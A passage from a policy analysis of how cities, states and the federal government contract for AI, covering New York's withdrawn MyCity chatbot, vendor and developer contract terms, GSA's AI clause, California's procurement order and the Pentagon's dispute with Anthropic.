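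In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said ending it would save money. A member of his transition team had seen the journalists' reports and suggested ending the chatbot as a way to save money. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

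### The record of enforcement

Neither the auditors nor the journalists describe any penalty for the companies that helped build the chatbot. The wider MyCity project shows how missing records can make enforcement difficult. New York paid Innovative Business Concepts $2.5 million to help plan the MyCity portal. Auditors repeatedly asked for the roadmap, detailed project plans and cost estimates listed in the company's contracts. The technology office said it had supplied hundreds of pages and had dropped or replaced some of the planned work. City rules require a change order for such changes, but the auditors found orders that added work and none that removed it. Without these records, both the city and the company would struggle to prove whether the company had failed to deliver the work or the city had changed its plans.

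Auditors can publicize a problem, but agencies can reject their advice. The technology office disagreed with all seven recommendations on MyCity. In August 2026 the state comptroller found that New York City had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on how its government should use AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*).

A city can often avoid a dispute over a breach by letting the contract lapse. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD’s ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024) named Chicago, Atlanta and Portland as cities that had decided against ShotSpotter. But dropping a system can be difficult. On 18 November 2026, Chicago's council gave its chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline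 for ShotSpotter replacement*). In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the system was still running in August after its contract had expired, and the city was negotiating with the company again (Bianchi and Lennon, 2026, *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all*).

Other cities continue to renew their ShotSpotter contracts. Detroit's council voted 5–4 in June to keep the gunshot detection system despite concerns about privacy and the $2.1 million cost, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026).

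None of these cases clearly involves a government withholding payment, ending a contract or barring a vendor because an AI system broke a behavior requirement. The closest may be the city that stopped paying for Zoom because of its notetaker, but that city objected to an unwanted feature rather than a failed test. The cases are too few, and too concentrated on one product, to show how rare such enforcement is across the country. Cities and vendors can also settle disputes privately, with a fee credit or a correction.

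## Passing requirements up to the model developer

When a chatbot's behavior violates a city's contract with a vendor, the cause may be a model that the vendor did not train and cannot change. The city can seek a remedy from the vendor, but the model's developer, which is best placed to fix the problem, may never have seen the contract. A requirement reaches the developer only if every business in between passes it on or the city deals with the developer directly.

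### The chain of contracts

Suppose the city in the earlier example buys its benefits chatbot through a reseller, which gets it from the small software company that built it. That company rents a language model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, and the cloud provider has its own agreement with the model developer. Under the city's contract, no more than 5% of answers may mislead residents.

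| Contract between | What can pass on | What is likely to stop it | Who can sue if the chatbot fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and reseller | All the city's terms, including the 5% limit | The reseller may refuse to promise anything about software it did not write | The city can sue the reseller for breaking any term it accepted |
| Reseller and software company | Any duty the reseller copies into this contract | The two companies may have signed before the city wrote its terms | The reseller can sue the software company if their contract includes the limit |
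| Software company and cloud provider | Security and data protection duties | The cloud provider offers the same terms to all its small customers | The software company can sue only over the cloud provider's own promises, which are unlikely to cover accuracy |
| Cloud provider and model developer | Whatever these two companies negotiated | Their agreement serves many customers, and one city's order is too small to reopen it | The cloud provider can sue the developer, but the city normally cannot |

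US law lets someone who didn't sign a contract enforce it if the contract shows that the companies signing it meant to give them that right. The city could ask the reseller and the software company to name it in their contract as having that right, so that it could sue the software company if the reseller went out of business. But a model developer has little reason to grant the same right to all of its customers' customers.

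Data requirements are easier to pass up to the model developer than accuracy requirements. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit the company from training models on what customers type in or get back. OpenAI makes a similar promise in the services agreement that the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for federal agencies, approved in April 2026. A city that wants to keep residents' questions out of training data can therefore rely partly on these promises. Both developers decline to guarantee accurate answers, so applying the 5% limit to them would require a new promise.

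### Ways to bind the developer

A flow-down clause requires the vendor to put a particular duty into its contracts with suppliers, and to make those suppliers do the same with theirs. For the chatbot, the duty might be to give 30 days' notice before anyone replaces the model. Such a clause works well with a subcontractor hired for one job, because the subcontractor can raise its price or turn down the work.

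The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told GSA that vendors rarely sign a separate contract with a model developer for each government job. It called what GSA wanted "flow ups" because small customers would be dictating terms to a large supplier. The association represents companies that would bear these duties, but its point is convincing for a software company with five customers, though less so for a large cloud provider with enough business to negotiate.

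If the vendor accepts a flow-down clause but never gets the developer's agreement, the vendor is in breach and the developer owes nothing. Before awarding the contract, the city can check for this by asking to see the term the developer signed.

A warranty from the vendor is simpler. The vendor promises a result, such as the 5% limit, no matter who made the model. The vendor cannot inspect the developer's training data, but it can test the chatbot, add checks on its answers or switch to another model, so holding it to an error rate is reasonable. But a warranty that the developer obtained all its training data legally would be little more than a guess, as the vendors' answers on the AI FactSheet suggest.

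A warranty won't fully protect the city if the vendor can't pay. Suppose the city buys directly from the software company for $150,000 a year, and the company pays Anthropic $10,000 a year for the model. Anthropic's standard terms limit most claims to the fees a customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the city won back its $150,000, the company could recover at most $10,000 from Anthropic, and probably nothing for wrong answers, because the terms disclaim accuracy. The company would have to absorb the loss or insure against it.

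The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to replace compulsory flow-down with a duty to disclose which models a product uses. If GSA kept the duty to vet suppliers, the association wanted vendors to be able to meet it with security audit reports, marketplace terms and written certifications, unless they actually knew of a violation. This approach would cost little, and naming the model would give California more information than its current notice rule does. But an "actual knowledge" standard would give vendors a reason not to look closely, and a security audit doesn't test whether the benefits chatbot gives the right income limit.

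A developer's documents can have legal force. OpenAI's GSA-approved agreement warrants that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects". A buyer should ask whether that documentation includes published test results or only user guides. If it includes test results, a serious gap between those results and the service's performance could be a breach of the warranty.

A vendor that uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, may have no developer to negotiate with. But the vendor can keep the same version for years and run the city's tests on the exact version residents will use. For a city worried mainly about unannounced changes, this control may be more useful than a developer's promise.

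The city can also contract directly with the developer. It can then sue the developer, but only over promises in that contract, and the developer usually writes the first draft.

### What developers' terms require of buyers

Buying through a reseller can also create a contract with the developer. OpenAI's GSA-approved agreement, which the reseller Carahsoft publishes on its website, is between OpenAI and the customer even if a reseller collects the payment. The customer accepts the agreement by accepting an order form.

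| Subject | OpenAI's GSA-approved agreement | Anthropic's standard commercial terms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No guarantee; the customer must evaluate outputs | No guarantee; the customer must evaluate outputs |
| Limit on liability | The previous 12 months' fees, with exceptions that include gross negligence | The previous 12 months' fees, except for the duty to defend customers against intellectual property claims |
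| Audit | A copy of the latest independent security audit, once a year on request | No audit right in the main terms |
| Version changes | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality, after which the customer has five business days to decide whether to cancel | No notice of model changes in the main terms |
| Evaluation data | No promise to share test results on accuracy, bias or safety | No such promise in the main terms |
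| Suspension of service | When the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency | Also if the customer breaks the usage policy or the service becomes much more expensive to provide |

OpenAI's document has been through federal review, while Anthropic's is a starting point that a state may be able to change. But federal review seems to have made little difference to OpenAI's terms on version changes. OpenAI's standard agreement has the same notice rule as the GSA-approved text, which adds a refund of unused fees if OpenAI discontinues a service. An update that made the benefits chatbot less accurate in Spanish might not count as reduced functionality under either document.

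These terms can also weaken a government's own. Massachusetts advises buyers to write on their purchase orders that the state's terms override any that conflict. Under OpenAI's GSA-approved agreement, however, terms in a customer's purchase order are "null and void". If a buyer used both documents, the state's terms could bind the reseller while OpenAI's agreement still determined OpenAI's obligations. The order form would be a better place for a requirement, because under that agreement it overrides the other documents, including OpenAI's service-specific terms, which the company can revise and which it updated on 13 November (*Service terms*, 2026).

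Developers' terms also restrict what buyers do. Anthropic's customers must follow its usage policy and answer reasonable questions about how they use its services. If a customer's use breaks the policy and someone sues Anthropic over it, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay any resulting judgment.

They must also warn users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. If the software company bought Claude directly from Anthropic on these terms, the benefits chatbot would have to carry such a warning. Residents who used the chatbot because they could not follow the city's benefits pages would then have to check its answers against those pages. The warning may be sensible, but it would not lower the chatbot's error rate. New York added a similar warning to its MyCity chatbot after journalists found serious errors.

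Either side can end Anthropic's standard agreement without giving a reason, although Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. A software company that has promised a city three years of service could therefore lose access to its model in a month. The company's contract with the city should say whether it may substitute another model, and require a new acceptance test if it does.

A limit on use can protect the public as well as the developer. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's Pentagon contract bars intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of Americans (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A city council could insist on a similar limit when its police department buys AI, so that the contract restricts the department as well as the vendor.

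### Direct deals with states

California's June 2026 agreement with Anthropic is the clearest example of a state dealing directly with a developer. StateScoop reported that the state had negotiated a contract. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom says the agreement includes a half-price rate, free staff training, technical help, and advice from Anthropic's developers on how agencies organize their work.

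The state's description mentions no requirements for the model's behavior, such as an accuracy standard or a limit on refusals. It also mentions no duty to keep a tested version available and no right for the state to run its own tests. The contract may have stricter terms, since press releases rarely list legal conditions. California's general provisions for generative AI may also apply. If they do and Anthropic signed as the vendor, the state's rule on liability for harmful hallucinations would apply to Anthropic, which trained the model. If a reseller signed instead, the rule would apply to the reseller.

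The contract could soon govern much of the state's use of Claude. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude*, which draws on reporting by Politico, quotes a prediction that many departments will move their existing use to it. The contract's protections and omissions would then affect all those departments. According to Maxwell (2026), in *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools*, the state released no estimate of costs or savings. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge how much bargaining power the state had.

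Even a direct contract cannot guarantee access to a particular model. Citing Reuters, Maxwell reports that in June federal officials, worried about national security, told Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They later restored access for some vetted organizations. Under Anthropic's standard terms, the company can suspend a service that the law prohibits and is not liable for the customer's losses. A state that depends on one model could ask in advance for terms that provide a refund and help moving to another model if it loses access.

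Massachusetts's purchase of ChatGPT, formally through Carahsoft, shows how hard it is to tell what a state has gained. The state's main public assurance was that employees' inputs would not train public models. OpenAI's GSA-approved agreement already contains that protection, so the state may not have had to bargain for it.

SamSearch's *Anthropic Unveils $15M Cyber Defense Initiative for State and Local Governments* describes a different kind of arrangement, a program involving California and Texas that gives governments credits to use Claude for finding and fixing security weaknesses. The description includes no standard that the model must meet.

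Developers write separate terms for some public customers. For example, Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* apply to schools and school districts. Cities could ask for a standard agreement of their own, with notice of model changes and a right to test, so that each city wouldn't have to negotiate alone.

### The federal government's AI clause

GSA has spent much of 2026 working out how responsible a vendor should be for another company's model. The first draft of its contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), made the vendor responsible for the compliance of every "Service Provider", defined as any company outside the contract that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system. That definition would include a model developer, even one several contracts removed from the vendor.

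The draft would have required the vendor to use only American AI systems and to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system was truthful and politically neutral. The system could not have refused a government request because of the vendor's or developer's discretionary policies, although the draft did not require anyone to retrain the model. This rule would have overridden many of the usage limits that developers place on buyers. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, does not mention such a rule in her account of the final clause.

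The draft's rule on replacing models would suit a city well. Before replacing a model, the vendor had to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to both the old and new versions, for 30 days if the change was major and 15 if it was minor. Either period is long enough for two caseworkers to score the benefits chatbot's full 800-question test, which would take each of them about a week.

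JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* warned that vendors might have to renegotiate their agreements with AI suppliers. GSA published a revised draft in June. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the revised draft required vendors to pass the clause through the whole supply chain, including to developers that were not party to the government's contract.

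Companies at both ends of the chain objected. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, thought it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of a model it did not control. Nvidia said that developers that never received government data should not have to protect it, and that the draft would exclude publishers of open models because they could not meet its terms. PSC (2026), an association of federal contractors, also said that flow-down to developers of open-weight models was unworkable.

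If GSA had accepted all these objections, it might have left no one responsible for how a model behaved. Palantir cannot retrain another company's model, but it chooses which models to offer and can test them or take them down. Nvidia's argument is strong for duties about data but weaker for duties about behavior, because a developer decides how its model is likely to answer a government's questions even if it never sees them.

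According to the Business Software Alliance, three senators also objected in a June letter that the clause exposed vendors to liability for AI subcontractors that had no contract with the government. Congress has restricted the Pentagon's power to require extra clauses in subcontracts for commercial products, but the restriction takes effect only once the Pentagon publishes a list of permitted clauses.

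The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a temporary departure from its usual regulations while it prepares a formal rule. Officials may add the clause to existing contracts. The table compares the final version with the first draft.

| Subject | First draft, March 2026 | Final clause, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | The vendor answers for any company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | The vendor passes the clause to AI subcontractors that handle government data, and makes "best efforts" to vet them |
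| Answers to factual questions | "Commercial efforts" to be truthful and neutral | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity |
| More bias or weaker safeguards | Notice within seven days of identifying the change | Notice within seven days of a material change |
| Government testing | At any time, with the government's own benchmarks | The government keeps the right to run automated tests |
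| Suspension | Until the vendor resolves performance problems | At any time |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for breach | Reasonable costs if the vendor broke the neutrality principles | No more than 25% of the value of the order |

Civil liberties groups had objected to the neutrality principles, and most of that language is gone. According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), officials can still ask vendors for documents and testing methods related to those principles. This gives the government some access to evaluation data, though a vendor can share only what the developer has given it.

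Whether the final clause applies to a model developer depends largely on where the model runs. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that a subcontractor is a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data in connection with the contract. If the vendor sends employees' questions to the developer's servers, the developer appears to fit this definition. If a cloud provider runs the same model and the developer never receives the questions, the developer probably does not. The clause would then bind the company that hosts the model but not the developer, which is the one that can retrain it.

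The vendor can use its flow-down terms, supplier vetting records, and subcontractor attestations to show that it complied. An attestation is only a signed statement, so officials might never see a developer's test results. The government's right to run its own tests is more useful because the results do not depend on what the developer chooses to share.

The seven-day notice rule has a similar weakness. A vendor can report only the changes it knows about, and OpenAI promises in its agreement to give notice only when an update materially reduces functionality. If a developer loosened a model's safeguards without removing any features, the vendor might find out only through its own tests. The vendor must also make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to answer factually, although many vendors can only configure it.

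Without the developer's help, a city could copy several parts of the federal clause, including the rights to test the system and suspend its use. It could also copy the rule that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, but that rule would bind a developer only if the developer accepted it.

Some cities may not need to copy the clause. Federal law lets state and local governments buy information technology through certain GSA contracts, and the first draft defined "Government" to include every buyer entitled to use GSA's services. A city that orders AI through one of these contracts should check whether it can run the tests and receive the notices itself, or whether only federal agencies can.

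## Whether state buyers can change what developers do

A developer can accept a state's contract terms and change nothing for its other customers, but many supporters of public purchasing hope for a wider effect. California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-5-26* of 30 March 2026 calls procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". If that is right, a safeguard that a state demands for its own employees could also protect private users.

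### When one product is cheaper than two

The argument that state buyers can change what developers do depends on the cost of keeping two versions of a product. Suppose a state will buy only printers that use little electricity. A manufacturer could make efficient printers for the state and keep selling the old ones to everyone else, but it would need two designs, two sets of parts and two repair manuals. Making every printer efficient may be cheaper.

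A company that faces such a rule has three choices, and each has a cost:

- P is the profit it loses if it refuses and gives up the sales.
- S is the cost of making and maintaining a separate version for the government.
- C is the cost of changing the product for everyone, including sales lost to customers who preferred the old one.

A company that cares only about profit will choose the cheapest option, so the state changes the wider market only if C is lower than both P and S.

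A government buyer is more likely to change what a developer does if it is large or shares a standard with other governments. Under a shared standard, the company could lose many governments' business at once, and it can satisfy them all with a single change. The change must also be cheap to make, and the company must have no easy way around the rule, such as selling the state a separate version or signing a promise that nobody checks.

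AI developers can often easily meet a state's requirements without changing their products for other customers, because separate versions of software can cost little. A developer can apply a filter, a data rule or a set of instructions to one customer's accounts only. The company mentioned earlier that trains its writing software on text from free accounts already treats groups of customers differently. Retraining a model costs much more, but a developer may not need to do that to satisfy one state.

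The cost to the developer also depends on what the state requires. Once a developer has written a notice about a new model for one state, it can send the notice to every customer for almost nothing. Keeping the old model available takes computing capacity, which is expensive. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 and attributed it primarily to capacity it had bought on short-term commitments.

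### What government business is worth to a developer

Massachusetts pays $13 per user per month for ChatGPT, and the price falls toward $9 as more employees join, according to Hoodline's *Healey's ChatGPT Gamble Hands 40,000 State Workers an AI Sidekick* (2026). At $13 a month, one user costs $156 a year.

California's state workforce is roughly 250,000 people, not counting the public universities. If half of them had a paid account with the same developer, the state would spend:

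250,000 × 0.5 × $156 = $19.5 million a year

Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, and California's accounts would provide about 0.03% of it.

State and local governments across the country employ about 20 million people. The table repeats the calculation for them, assuming every employee has an account.

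| Buyer | Paid users | Spending per year at $13 a month | Share of $68 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, half of state employees | 125,000 | $19.5 million | 0.03% |
| California, all state employees | 250,000 | $39 million | 0.06% |
| All state and local governments, half of employees | 10 million | $1.56 billion | 2.3% |
| All state and local governments, all employees | 20 million | $3.12 billion | 4.6% |

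Even half is a generous assumption for the whole country, because many of these employees are teachers, bus drivers and police officers who may not need a paid assistant. At $9 a month, the 2.3% in the third row would fall to 1.6%. The table also counts all the business as going to one developer, but governments divide it among several.

The larger figures would matter to any company, but less so at the current rate of growth. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, more than three times what 10 million government users would pay in a year. Over the same period, lower prices and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million, roughly 30 times California's hypothetical bill.

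Profit is a better measure of P than revenue. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15% in the third quarter. At the same margin, California's accounts would produce about $2.9 million a year in profit. On those figures alone, Anthropic would lose money if it made a change costing $3 million a year just to keep California as a customer.

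The calculation leaves out some spending. Governments pay for models indirectly when they buy a benefits chatbot or a translation service, and some of that money reaches the developer. They may also pay by the amount of computing they use, and an AI agent that processes thousands of forms could cost far more than an employee's account. But California would have to spend $680 million a year, about 35 times the estimate, to provide even 1% of Anthropic's revenue.

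It also leaves out the value of a government as a reference customer, whose name helps a company sell to others. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that OpenAI would give each participating federal agency ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 for a year. OpenAI may have expected agencies to pay more later, or other customers to be reassured by the government's choice. Massachusetts offered similar publicity when its officials described the state as the first to deploy the tool across its workforce, as Government Technology reported.

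A developer that wants a well-known customer may agree to terms that the revenue would not justify. The state has the most influence before it chooses a developer, while several are still competing. If two models are about equally good, a promise to share test results could decide the award. But a state can also use its influence to get a discount, and discounts feature much more prominently than safeguards in the state deals announced in 2026. If the state pays almost nothing, it also has little influence after the award, because it can't withhold much payment.

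### Green buildings and accessible software

The best evidence that purchasing rules can spread comes from construction. During the 2000s, some California cities required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a green building standard run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied whether private builders, whom the rules did not cover, also adopted the standard.

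Simply comparing cities with and without such a rule would have been misleading, because a city whose residents care about the environment is more likely to pass one, and its private builders are more likely to build green anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched cities that had rules with similar cities that did not, and tracked the adoption of green building over time. They also used instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating a policy's effect from the local conditions that led to it.

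The study found that the cities' rules increased private adoption of LEED. The rules also led local suppliers to invest in green building expertise, which helps explain the increase. An architect who has learned the standard to design a city library can offer it to an office owner at little extra cost.

The comparison with similar cities makes this much stronger evidence than a list of successful projects. But no matching method can remove every difference between cities, and a private builder's use of LEED is not a measure of the energy saved.

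AI differs from construction in ways that weaken the effect. One city can be an important customer for architects and builders, who often work for public and private clients in the same area, but a model developer sells worldwide. LEED also gave every city the same standard, with an outside body to certify buildings, while governments have no common standard for how a chatbot should behave.

Government buyers are likely to have more influence over the small companies that sell AI products to local governments. A firm whose only customers are 20 cities would find it hard to refuse a rule that 12 of them shared. It would probably not want to maintain two products, so the other eight cities would benefit too. Some of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied asked for changes to a system's design after an assessment, but they asked vendors, not the developers of the underlying models.

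Accessibility rules provide a precedent for software. In 1998 Congress strengthened Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies, with some exceptions, to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. A technology trade association publishes a standard form, the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, on which companies explain how far a product meets the rules. State agencies and universities often ask for the same form, so a company can answer hundreds of customers with one document. Because all of them can see any fault listed on the form, the company has a reason to fix it in the main product.

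The form makes it easier to answer buyers' questions, but a completed form does not prove that the product is accessible. Companies often assess their own products, and a buyer who does not test the product may never notice an error. GovRAMP, a nonprofit program called StateRAMP until 2025, provides a stronger check for cloud security. An outside assessor reviews a product's security, and participating governments can rely on the result instead of doing their own reviews.

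A shared review of AI behavior would be harder to design than one of accessibility. Once a tester confirms that a screen reader recognizes a button, the button will normally keep working until someone changes the software, but a chatbot can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Its error rate also depends on the local rules and web pages it uses, so a national assessor could check some of its general behavior but not, for example, whether it gives the right income limit in Fresno.

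### California's order N-5-26

California's order is an ambitious attempt to use state purchasing in this way. It gave the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology 120 days, until 28 July 2026, to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. A company would attest to its policies and safeguards on three subjects and explain them:

- the exploitation or distribution of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent
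- models that display harmful bias, or that lack the governance to reduce it
- violations of civil rights and civil liberties, including free speech, voting and protection from unlawful surveillance

The list is open-ended, so the departments could have added other subjects. But a company could meet an attestation requirement by describing policies it already has. The order doesn't mention model testing, a maximum error rate or an outside reviewer.

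The order only required the departments to send the governor recommendations for certifications that "may be incorporated" into contracting, but early accounts made it sound stronger. StateScoop's *California tightens AI vendor oversight through executive order* (2026) reported that it requires companies seeking contracts to demonstrate how their systems reduce certain risks. In Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026), the lawyer Cat Casey predicted that from 28 July the new standards would "start gating access to the fourth largest economy in the world". But a company that lost state contracts could still sell to businesses and households in California.

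Law firms were more cautious about the order's legal effect. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* says that the order lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to reconsider existing contracts. Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the order puts no binding duties on AI companies. The firm still sees value in attestations, because a company that misrepresents its safeguards to win a contract could face fraud claims. That threat gives companies a reason to be truthful about weak safeguards, but not necessarily to improve them. It also works best for specific statements, because the state could disprove a company's claim that it blocks known abuse images more easily than a claim that it takes bias seriously.

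The order also requires California's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk, which can shut the company out of government work. If the officer finds the designation improper, the two departments must issue guidance so that state agencies can easily keep buying from the company. Ropes & Gray says many people see this as a reaction to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. However, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in March, and the order covers "new" designations, so the officer may not have had to review that one. The state went ahead with its half-price Claude deal in June despite the label, according to Constantin (2026), *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price*.

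A third part of the order required the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the state's contractor responsibility rules, including its powers to suspend companies or declare them ineligible for contracts. The aim is to keep the state from contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Losing all state business is a heavier penalty than losing one contract. But a lawsuit can take years, and if the company settles, the court may never make such a finding.

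It is unclear whether the departments met the July deadline. The order required them to submit their recommendations to the governor but not to publish them. No certification resulting from the order appears to be in use. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, cites the March order in its list of the state's work on AI but mentions no certification or recommendation from it.

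The March order also called for wider use of AI in government, and progress on that is easier to see. It asked agencies to give employees access to vetted AI tools within the same 120 days. California announced its agreement with Anthropic in June and opened its own assistant, Poppy, to all departments in July.

Newsom seems not to have expected purchasing alone to change developers' safety practices. In the September order, he told officials to study amendments to state law, including a requirement that independent organizations verify the safety documents that frontier developers file. That requirement would apply to developers whether or not they sold anything to the state.

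### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

If purchasing power can make a developer change its policy, the Pentagon should be better able to use it than any state. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). That is about ten times what California would spend per year in the calculation above.

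Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which would have removed both. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion:

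| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gives the company until 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that using Claude in the department's systems is a significant supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most |

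The department relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work the department considered authorized. Any government that depends on a model its developer can update could have the same concern.

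On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

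So far, the Pentagon has not obtained the two changes it wanted. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, including about $4.7 billion in the first quarter. At the first-quarter rate, the whole Pentagon contract was worth about four days of revenue.

The label threatened more than the contract, because it also affected defense contractors. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Yet the company's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, but the company could clearly survive losing a very large customer.

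The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an imperfect guide to what states could achieve. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to abandon limits that the company had publicly defended, and a developer would more readily agree to a discount or a reporting procedure. States also tend to ask for additional safeguards, which a developer may be glad to advertise, but requiring a safeguard that the developer already has doesn't change what it does.

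A buyer can also get what it wants by switching suppliers instead of persuading its current one. The Pentagon, for example, also has a contract with OpenAI. A state can switch if another developer offers better terms and the state can manage the move. The Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and a city whose benefits office relies on a single chatbot may need longer.

### Changes that developers have made for governments

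No developer appears to have said publicly that it changed a general model or policy because a city or state customer asked. The closest examples do not show such a change. Massachusetts announced that its employees' inputs would not train public models, but OpenAI's federal agreement includes the same protection. Anthropic's terms for schools and school districts do not apply to its other customers.

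The lack of a public example is weak evidence that state buyers have no influence, because negotiations are private and a developer has little reason to tell other customers that it makes concessions. A product manager might also add a feature that several states requested and not record where the idea came from. But those who argue that state purchasing can change what developers do need at least one clear case, and so far they rely mostly on predictions.

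The federal government provides a clearer example. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, which it said were less likely to refuse work with classified material. Government customers had influenced how a model behaved, but Anthropic offered them separate models instead of changing the ones it sold to everyone else, as the cost argument predicts when S is lower than C. A state that asked for stricter behavior might also get a separate model, and its residents would still use the ordinary one at work and at home.

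### How much influence to expect

The law firm Ropes & Gray makes the best case for California's influence, arguing that companies that build systems to meet the state's rules typically use them everywhere, as happened with privacy law. Smaller companies may adopt the state's standards as a credential. Large companies may copy the requirements into their own contracts. This could matter more than the state's purchases because private customers provide most of a developer's revenue.

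The comparison with privacy law is weaker than it looks because California's privacy law covers many companies that have no government customers, whereas a company can avoid a purchasing rule by not selling to the state. It is more plausible that private buyers would copy the state's standards, and the green building study offers some support for this. But they can copy only a published standard, and California does not appear to have published one under the March order.

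Casey writes in Bloomberg Government that any government can set its own purchasing standards, so vendors could face 50 sets of conflicting rules. Such conflicts weaken the pressure on developers because no single change satisfies every buyer, which makes separate versions more attractive. The Pentagon and California have already used purchasing in opposite ways with the same company.

Sceptics are right to doubt that a single state can change what developers do. California's spending is too small to make a developer retrain its main model, and the developer could often satisfy the state by changing a setting on the state's accounts. The sceptics' case is weaker when a group of governments agrees on one modest demand. Suppose that states and cities with half the country's public employees all asked for 30 days' notice before a model changed. If half of those employees had accounts with one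 developer, that developer would have about $780 million a year at stake. It could meet the demand by writing one notice, and it would save almost nothing by withholding the notice from its other customers.

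## Which conditions a state or city may lawfully impose

A state that uses its purchases to influence AI developers takes a legal risk. Courts give a government much more freedom when it acts as a customer, deciding what to buy and on what terms, than when it acts as a regulator, telling companies how to behave in general. A government that refuses to buy from companies in order to control their general behavior is acting as a regulator, just as if it had passed a law.

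The difference between purchasing and regulating matters because of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state and local law. Congress can write a preemption clause into a statute, and courts can also infer preemption from a statute's purpose. Unless Congress indicates otherwise, courts generally assume that a statute restricting state regulation leaves governments free to manage their own purchases. If a court decides that a purchasing rule is regulation, the rule loses this protection, but it may still be legal, because states may regulate where federal law and the Constitution allow it.

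### Four Supreme Court cases

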